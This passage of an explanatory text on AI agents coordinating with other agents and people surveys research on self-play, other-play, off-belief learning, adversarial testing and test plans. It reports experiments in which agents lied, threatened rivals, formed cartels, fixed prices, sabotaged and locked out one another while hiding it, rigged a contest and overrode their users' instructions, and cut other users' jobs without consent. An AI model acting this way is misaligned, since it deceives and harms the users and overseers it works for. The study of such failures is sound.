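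Developers who train AI agents face a similar choice. Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that after Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, it began to lie, threaten its rivals and form illegal cartels in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated contest between AI-run businesses. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to this training combined with some business-specific training, and the behaviour disappeared when it left both out for Opus 4.8. Anderson concludes that we are far from knowing how to make agents that are hard to exploit but don't start needless fights.

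### Three agents and one codebase

Anthropic produced a spiral among AI agents in an experiment published in August 2026. The researchers told three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite the same server software, each in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model.

Every model quickly assumed that somebody was obstructing it on purpose. The agents used increasingly aggressive methods to protect their own work and sabotage the others'. They locked one another out of the system, shut down one another's programs and disguised their interference.

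The agents correctly noticed that others were undoing their work but misjudged why. Once an agent retaliates, however, it is committing the sabotage it was accused of, so an agent that joins the fight late sees real sabotage. The agents were copies of one model, which probably made this worse because copies tend to make the same mistake at the same time. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents that could talk to each other while playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma all settled on the same strategy and defected together.

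Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent forcibly shutting the others out or were never settled. In other episodes, all but one of the agents gave up. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. Agents that reached a truce had often recognised that the others were following conflicting instructions. They apologised in messages left with the code, removed what they had planted and asked for a human to step in.

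The 98% figure measures how the conflicts ended and is a poor measure of the damage done before then. In some runs, Mythos 5 first locked the other agents out, and only later reversed this and made peace. Anthropic observes that more capable models are not necessarily better coordinated, and can use force sooner.

A truce between agents can also fail their users. In several episodes, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to let a performance contest decide which programming language would win. The agent assigned to Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and the losing agents then abandoned their users' instructions. This was better than sabotage, but the agents had decided a question that their users should have decided.

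### What a reverted change shows

Suppose an agent finds that somebody has reverted one of its changes. It starts with a 5% belief that a saboteur is at work, and otherwise assumes an unaware colleague. A saboteur would revert the change with probability 90%, and the colleague, who may simply be tidying up, with probability 60%. By Bayes' rule,

P(saboteur | reverted) = (0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.6) = 0.045 / 0.615 ≈ 0.07.

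The agent's belief that there is a saboteur rises only from 5% to 7%, because a reverted change is nearly as likely without one. An agent that makes an accusation after one reverted change has ignored either how rare saboteurs are or how often colleagues interfere with each other's work unintentionally.

Repeated reverts can lead an agent to overestimate the probability of sabotage if it fails to consider a colleague with conflicting orders, who would undo the change as persistently as a saboteur. An agent that omits this type and treats each revert as fresh evidence raises its belief in sabotage to 57% after eight in a row. Suppose it instead gives this type a prior of 20% and a 90% chance of reverting each change, leaving 75% for the unaware colleague and 5% for the saboteur. The probability of sabotage after eight reverts is then only 18%, and it can never exceed 20% however many follow,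 because the saboteur and the colleague with conflicting orders are equally likely to revert each change.

Asking the other party about its task can help the agent distinguish a colleague with conflicting orders from a saboteur. Suppose 80% of such colleagues would reply with an account the agent can check, and 20% of saboteurs could fake one. If the agent initially puts the probability of sabotage at 20%, such a reply lowers it to about 6%, and the absence of one raises it to 50%. These figures are illustrative, but the agent would learn more by asking once than by watching for a ninth revert, unless the question were a very poor test.

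The agent can then decide what to do using the threshold discussed earlier. If locking out an innocent colleague causes a loss of 1 and leaving a saboteur at work causes a loss of 3, a lockout is justified only when the probability of sabotage is above 1/4. Neither one revert nor eight would be enough, though an unanswered question might be. If making a backup involves a loss of 0.1 and would prevent the whole loss of 3, it is worthwhile when the probability is above about 3%. At 7%, the agent should therefore back up its work but leave its colleague's access alone.

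### Agents that serve different users

Agents also interfere with one another when nobody has given them incompatible tasks. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each serve a different user but share a resource. Its 77 scenarios covered a computing budget, a queue for merging software changes, a clinic's calendar, and group orders and bookings. Each scenario compared a team of separate agents with a single coordinator that served every user. The teams generally did worse, often by a wide margin. With a shared computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result, while the coordinator achieved 64%.

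Much of the interference in group orders came from messages that arrived too late. In each scenario, one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. Depending on the model, at least one agent acted against that request in 65% to 77% of the team episodes. Somebody had nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but it reached that agent's working context in time in only 47% to 67% of episodes. When it did, the order matched the request 56% to 68% of the time, compared with 19% to 36% when it didn't. A user whose request wasn't met might well have blamed an agent that never saw it. But agents also often ignored requests they had received.

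Some interference was deliberate but not obviously malicious. In the computing budget scenario, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode. Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 never did. Episodes with such interference usually had better overall results than other episodes of the same scenario, so the agents may have been setting priorities that nobody else would set. Sonnet 5, one of the models compared, also judged whether there had been consent, and the researchers did not check its judgments against human judgments.

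The table shows what helped, with Opus 5's results first and Sonnet 5's second. The percentages are shares of the best possible result for the budget and the merge queue, and success rates for the other two.

| Shared resource | Separate agents | Coordinator | Change | Result of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30 / 12 | 64 / 32 | An extra agent as team lead, told to rank jobs by value | Better than the leaderless team at every size; better than the coordinator with 4 or 8 users |
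| Merge queue | 81 / 78 | 92 / 93 | A lead, a stated order of priority and an early decision on what to drop | 97 / 97 |
| Clinic calendar | 70.5 / 65.3 | 84.3 / 74.2 | Rules to book urgent patients the same day, use facts from other callers and book before the call ends | 95.3 / 91.8 |
| Group orders that had failed | 45.5 / 30.3 on a plain rerun | not comparable | No order until the agent has read its messages | 73.1 / 62.3 |

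No single remedy worked everywhere. Letting only a lead place the group order made almost no difference, because a lead can also order before reading its messages. Written rules against overriding others helped the Claude teams with group orders, but the overriding continued. In the merge queue, Opus 5 agents that knew the order of priority did about as well without a lead as with one. The result with a lead comes from only five episodes per scenario, so the gap between 97% and the coordinator's score is weaker evidence than the other gains.

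### What the agent should do

An agent that meets interference should first look for conflicting orders. It can check task lists, messages left with the code and calendar entries for signs that someone else has been assigned overlapping work. This comes first because, as the calculation above shows, an agent that has never considered conflicting orders will interpret persistent interference as malice. Anthropic's agents often made peace after recognising the conflict, which makes this step plausible, but it is untested because nobody told a comparison group to look for one.

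If the records don't settle the matter, the agent should ask, and it should read what others have already sent before it acts again. Experiments on communication have had mixed results. With the computing budget, Opus 5 teams that could exchange messages achieved 30%, and silent teams achieved 7%. But in the clinic, silent Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81.0% of cases, compared with 69.5% for teams that could talk, on the episodes both ran. The silent agents could still read shared patient notes, so the extra channel may have added more distraction than information. There is much clearer support for the rule that agents must read before ordering.

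What the agent writes also matters. In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, Heo, Kim and Suh (2026) placed agents that really were misaligned, including some that said one thing and did another, in four-player teams in a cooking game and ran 720 episodes. Teams coped better when a single message named both the culprit and the problem, and this mattered more than noticing that something was wrong. Heo and colleagues suggest that agents should direct their suspicion at particular behaviour instead of becoming warier of everybody. A message such as "your last three changes undid mine, and my task is to move this service to Rust" does this without accusing anybody, and gives an honest colleague something to answer.

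While it waits, the agent should use only measures it can undo. It can save a copy of its work, move to a separate branch of the code or pause its own changes. It should not delete a colleague's work or remove their access. If the damage is serious and continuing, it can ask whoever runs the system for a temporary freeze that applies to everyone, including itself. The theory of noisy games and the experiments on people both support limited retaliation with a way back to cooperation. None of the experiments with software agents tested a rule that limits agents to reversible measures. A leaked password is also much harder to deal with than a file the agent can copy, because nobody can undo the leak.

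If the agents' orders conflict, a person should settle the conflict, because an agent has no authority to decide which user loses. Agents that can agree on a truce can also collude. In one of Anthropic's pricing games, rival sellers with a private channel had fixed minimum prices by the third round. The agent should therefore report both the conflict and the proposed truce, including what each side would give up.

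The evidence for this last step is indirect. Agents in the codebase experiment asked for human help, but the experiment did not measure whether a human's decision would have ended the conflict sooner or better. The nearest tests used a lead AI as the authority, which helped with the computing budget but not with group orders. A human arbiter would know more about what the users want but would answer more slowly, so the agents need instructions for what to do while they wait. The safest default is for all of them to stop changing the disputed part and continue the rest of their work.

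## Training and testing with unfamiliar agents

Many AI agents learn to deal with others by practising with copies of themselves, a method called *self-play*. The agent controls every player and improves all their strategies together, so it learns what works with a partner who reasons as it does and follows the same conventions. Training can build in the assumption that partners will be like this without anyone stating it, and testing the agent with another copy can't reveal it.

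In the joint-project game, self-play can settle on either stable equilibrium. If the copies start by joining 90% of the time, joining earns 3.6 on average and they learn to always join. If they start at 50%, joining earns only 2 and they learn to stay out. Suppose two companies train agents separately, and one agent learns to join while the other learns to stay out. Each company sees its agent do as well as it can with copies of itself, with the first earning 4 and the second 3. When the two agents meet, the one that joins earns 0.

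### Cooking with people

The assumption does less harm in two-player zero-sum games, where an opponent's mistakes can only help an agent that plays an equilibrium strategy. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, show that a partner's mistakes can hurt the agent when both players share one payoff. In their competitive example, the agent expects a payoff of 3 against a perfect opponent and gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In their cooperative example, it expects 8 with a perfect partner and gets 1 when the partner makes a mistake.

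The researchers tested this in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks put onions in pots and deliver the soup. Some agents trained by self-play, others in a small population of similar agents, and a third kind with a model of human play. The researchers recorded about 16 games played by pairs of people in each kitchen, built the model by imitating the play in some of these games, and kept the rest for testing.

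The self-play agents did extremely well when paired with copies of themselves. They struggled to match even a program that imitated people when paired with a simulated person built from the games set aside. Training in a population did not solve the problem. The agents trained with the human model did much better, although that model was crude.

The researchers then had 60 people play with the agents in five kitchens. The agent trained with the human model scored highest in three kitchens and about level with the best alternative in the other two. Its overall advantage over agents trained by self-play was statistically significant (p = 0.01). But the researchers had removed 41 games, many of them because people seemed to be testing the agent instead of cooking. With those games included, the advantage fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). The second result matters because an agent in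 ordinary use will also meet people who test it.

The self-play agents had picked up rigid habits. In one kitchen they used only the top pot, so they stood waiting for a soup while their human partner filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen they expected everybody to walk in one direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people partly compensated by learning the agents' habits, which would explain why the gap was smaller with real people than in simulation.

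Training partners can also share the wrong goal. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent trained with partners who worked in different ways but all made onion soup, because it was the quickest way to score. When a person wanted to make tomato soup, the agent spoiled it.

### Other-play

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, study how an agent should act with a partner it has never met when they can't rely on a shared habit. In their example, two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine, but nothing distinguishes these nine, so two separately trained agents match only one time in nine and average 0.11 points. The sensible choice is the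 tenth lever, because it is the only one both can single out.

*Other-play* builds this reasoning into training. The designer lists the game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling it that change nothing important, such as swapping two of the equal levers. The agent then trains with a copy of itself whose labels have been shuffled at random. It maximises

the average of *J*(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all symmetries φ,

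where *J* is the team's score, π₁ and π₂ are the two players' strategies, and φ relabels the second. A convention that depends on arbitrary labels fails under this shuffling, so the agent learns to avoid it.

The main test was Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. They use a limited number of hints to tell each other about colours and numbers, and can score up to 25 points. The colours are interchangeable. Self-play agents averaged 23.97 with the partner they had trained with and 2.52 with separately trained agents. For example, one agent hinted a colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner understood "play your second card". Other-play raised the average for separately trained agents to 15.32, and to 22.07 when the agents also practised predicting which cards were playable.

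Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with an other-play agent, averaging 15.75 points, and one with a strong self-play agent, averaging 9.15. The trial was small and preliminary, but it also shows that testing agents only with one another can miss how badly they will do with people. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in the random numbers used in training.

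Other-play can only remove conventions that depend on symmetries the designer has identified. The numbers on Hanabi cards aren't interchangeable, so agents can still attach arbitrary meanings to them.

### Off-belief learning

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) removes conventions more thoroughly and then brings them back one level at a time. A level-1 agent interprets its partner's past actions as if they were chosen at random, so a hint that a card is green means only that the card is green. But the agent expects its partner to play sensibly from now on. A level-2 agent interprets past actions as those of a level-1 player, and so on.

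A level-1 player in the models described earlier expects its partner's future actions to be random too, so it can't plan anything that needs the partner's help. In a small game that illustrates this, Alice sees whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog. She can turn on a lamp without losing points, give up 5 points to let Bob see the pet, or end the game for 1 point. If the game continues, Bob can guess the pet, which gains the team 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong, or he can end the game for half a point.

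Self-play agents use the lamp as a code for the pet. Agents trained separately disagree about the code half the time, so they average 0 points together. An ordinary level-1 Alice expects Bob to act at random even if he sees the pet, so she takes the 1 point. With off-belief learning, Bob ignores the lamp because a random Alice would turn it on for either pet. Alice spends points to show him the pet and he guesses correctly, so agents trained this way score 5 points with any partner trained the same way.

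The table gives average scores in two-player Hanabi. The bot in the last column learned by imitating people's games. The self-play agents came from the earlier study and used different networks, so their scores are only roughly comparable.

| Training method | With itself | With a separately trained copy | With the human-like bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
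| Ordinary level-k | 16.97 | 17.17 | 13.03 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The level-1 agent uses no conventions, yet it scores 5 points more than other-play with the human-like bot. Additional levels help less and less, and sometimes lower the score. With a bot that communicates mainly through card numbers, the level-2 agent scored 15.99 and the level-4 agent 14.46. Even ordinary level-k, the weakest method when paired with itself, beats other-play with the human-like bot. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) later made ordinary level-k more competitive by training all the levels at the same time.

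The theory guarantees that off-belief learning leads to the same strategy from the same starting point, but only if players take turns. When they act at the same time, the designer has to impose an order, and a different order can produce a different strategy. The agents also don't adapt to a partner's conventions during a game, though people often do.

### Human-AI coordination in 2025 and 2026

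Separately trained agents can now coordinate in Hanabi without specialised methods. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) used ordinary self-play with a large bonus for keeping choices varied during training. After training, each agent always took its most probable action. These agents played better with separately trained copies than agents trained by any earlier method. In Yokai, another cooperative game, a bonus large enough to make every training run agree also led to extremely poor play, so agents can be compatible without playing well.

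Agents are usually tested with partners from separate training runs of the same code, which might make them look more compatible than they would be if different companies had built them. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* by training other-play agents for Yokai with 22 variants of the code. Eleven variants produced competent agents, which averaged 4.89 points with agents from the same variant and 4.85 with agents from other variants, so the usual test seems adequate here. But the study did not test partners trained by methods other than other-play.

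People remain much harder for AI agents to work with. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built stand-ins for human Hanabi players from more than 147,000 recorded games, which they keep on a server so that nobody can train against them. They tested several kinds of agent, including one based on the language model DeepSeek-R1, and concluded that current methods have significant difficulty working with people. The stand-ins learned from one online community, whose members follow a shared set of conventions, so an agent could do well on this test and still confuse a casual player.

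Results in *Overcooked* are more encouraging. Carroll and colleagues had suggested that an agent trained in many different kitchens might have to learn more general ways of cooperating. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jha and colleagues confirmed this in 2025, when self-play across many kitchens produced agents that worked well with people. Zhang and colleagues varied both the kitchens and the partners. Their agent also learned to predict what would happen next, which requires anticipating its partner.

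In a simpler task, where two agents had to meet at one of two places, agents trained by varying only the surroundings scored about half as much as the new ones when both the partner and the locations were unfamiliar. In *Overcooked*, 73 people each played one short game with six kinds of agent. The new agent scored highest, although it had never seen the test kitchen and most of the others had trained in it. People also found it more adaptable and less frustrating than the others.

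The new agent also seemed to estimate how skilled its partner was. It put an onion in the nearest pot when it had a well-trained partner, relying on the partner to finish that soup, but walked to a fuller pot and completed the soup itself when its partner was poorly trained. This is good evidence of progress, but the people played in only two kitchens, and the agent's training partners were six self-play agents saved at different stages of training.

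### The Go adversaries

Self-play can leave exploitable weaknesses even when the agents have opposed goals, although it should be safer in that case because each copy benefits from any weakness it finds in the other. Go programs trained this way are far stronger than any human. In 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a leading Go program, running at superhuman settings. The adversary won by tricking KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. Typically, it got KataGo to form a circular group of stones that it could surround and capture. Human experts learned to do the same without a computer's help, and the attack also worked against other strong programs.

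Several of the same researchers tested three defences in 2024. They trained the program on hand-made examples of the attack, trained it repeatedly against new adversaries, and changed the design of its neural network. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained adversary. Most successful new attacks were variations on the same circular strategy.

Go is far too large for the exact exploitability checks described earlier, and an agent's long winning record shows only that its opponents so far have not found the best reply to its strategy.

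### Adversaries with goals of their own

The same kind of search often fails when the players share a goal. An adversary trained only to lower its partner's score can refuse to help or ruin the task, and the partner learns nothing useful because no strategy would have done better. In *Overcooked*, some agents trained by earlier methods stood in front of the plates. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, prevent this sabotage by requiring the adversary's strategy to be a best response to something its partner might do.

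Suppose an agent in the joint-project game could also sabotage the project, which would give the agent −2 and its partner −1. The rule excludes sabotage, which is never a best response because staying out always gives a higher payoff. It allows staying out, which is the best response to a partner who stays out.

Their method, *rational policy gradient*, enforces the rule with an extra agent called a manipulator. The adversary tries to maximize its own reward, mostly in games with the manipulator. The manipulator adjusts its play so that the adversary learns habits that hurt the agent under test. The researchers discard the manipulator after training and keep the adversary.

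In one kitchen, a self-play agent scored 240 when paired with itself but only 4.6 when paired with an adversary found this way. The agent expected both cooks to move around each other clockwise. The adversary moved anticlockwise, which is equally sensible, so the two blocked each other.

Training with such adversaries can also make agents more robust. In one game, two players who cannot see each other should collect coins of the same colour. A self-play agent's average score fell from 0.98 in training to 0.16 under the more damaging of two attacks that obeyed the rule. An agent trained to do well against rational adversaries scored 0.72 under the same attack, but only 0.65 in training. A version that searched for partners with whom the agent had the most regret scored higher, with 0.93 in training and 0.84 under attack.

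The joint-project game suggests why regret may be the better target. An adversary that minimises the agent's payoff stays out, so the agent learns to stay out too and misses the 4 it could get with a willing partner. Regret also counts that missed gain. None of these experiments involved people. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) instead addresses sabotage by limiting the adversary to partners that a generative model can produce, and includes a study with 40 people.

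### Adversaries with unknown goals

Sometimes a teammate really is faulty or under an attacker's control, and the rest of the team doesn't know which teammate it is or what the attacker wants. Preparing only for the worst attack can leave the team badly prepared for milder ones. Kazari and Dán (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, therefore sort attacks by how much damage they do to a team that plays its normal strategy:

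severity = (normal score − score under attack) / (normal score − score under the worst attack).

Suppose a team normally scores 100 and the worst attack reduces its score to 20. If this range is divided into four equal bands, the mildest band contains attacks that leave the team with at least 80. The method finds the most damaging attack in each band and trains the team against these attacks. During play, each agent estimates which teammate is compromised and how severely, and adjusts its strategy.

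Kazari and Dán prove that a strategy designed for the mildest band falls at most 20 points short of the best reply to any attack in that band. For a strategy designed only for the worst attack overall, the corresponding limit is 80. The proof assumes that the players can see the full state of the game and that the strategy is designed for the right band, so it does not directly cover a team that has to guess the band.

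The method was tested in several simulated games, including StarCraft battles with five units on the team. Without an attack, the team trained with this method won 98% of its battles, about as often as a team with ordinary training. When one unit played to minimise the team's score, using an attack unfamiliar to the team, the team won 72%. A team trained with the best earlier method won 35%, and a team with ordinary training won none. A team trained against that exact attack won 75%. Against a stealthier attack, the team trained with the new method won 52%, compared with 83% for a team trained against it, so unfamiliar attacks can still reduce a team's win rate considerably.

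The choice of training attacks also mattered. A team trained against four fixed attacks, which the researchers had designed to differ in severity and detectability, won only 14% of battles against the stealthier attack. All the experiments assumed at most one compromised teammate, whose goal did not change during an episode.

### Tests for language-model agents

Copies of one language model share habits too, so a developer who tests an agent only with copies can miss the same kinds of failure. In the driving case described at the beginning, two copies of GPT-3.5 blocked an emergency vehicle because one had learned to pull right and the other left. If the developer had paired each copy only with others trained the same way, the tests would not have revealed this conflict.

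Tests of negotiation also need an objective measure of the result. In Anthropic's office market, weaker agents got worse prices, but people's fairness ratings did not reflect this. A developer can give each simulated buyer and seller a private value for the item, then check how often they make a worthwhile trade and how they split the gain. Swapping the two agents' roles helps separate bargaining skill from a favourable starting position.

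### A test plan

A designer can combine four kinds of test, since each can reveal mistakes that the others miss.

| Test | How to run it | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Searched-for adversary | Train a partner to find the agent's weaknesses, once without restrictions and once with the rule that it must pursue a reward of its own | That no weakness remains, since the search may have missed one |
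| Held-out partners | Use people and other developers' agents that played no part in training | How the agent will do with kinds of partner missing from the set |
| Mixed depths | Include partners who don't reason about others, partners who reason one or more steps ahead, and some who change partway through | How the agent will do with partners whose reasoning does not fit any of these levels |
| Altered payoffs | Change the numbers so that the best action changes, and reword the instructions | Whether the agent can handle new actions or rules |

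In the joint-project game, testers can vary the payoff for staying out. If the partner joins half the time, the agent should stay out when that payoff is 3 and join when it is 1. An agent that makes the same choice in both versions may have memorised an answer, or may be too cautious or too trusting in general. Running both versions with partners who join more or less often will help distinguish these explanations.

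For every partner, the designer should record the agent's payoff, the best payoff available with that partner and the payoff the agent could have guaranteed. The difference between the first two is what the agent missed, and comparing the first with the third shows whether the agent would have done better by ignoring its model. The worst results matter as well as the average, because an average over many good partners can hide a failure with one incompatible partner.

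The number of different partners matters more than the number of games. If an agent does well with 30 partners drawn at random from those it will meet, it could still fail with up to about 10% of that population, at 95% confidence. Lowering that figure to 1% takes about 300 partners without a failure. Playing a thousand more games with the same partner would measure the agent's performance with that partner more precisely but would not lower the figure.

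When a test partner exposes a weakness, the designer will usually train the agent against that partner, which is then no longer unfamiliar. To test the repaired agent, the designer needs a new search for weaknesses and new held-out partners. The Go defences would have looked successful if the researchers had tried only the old attacks.
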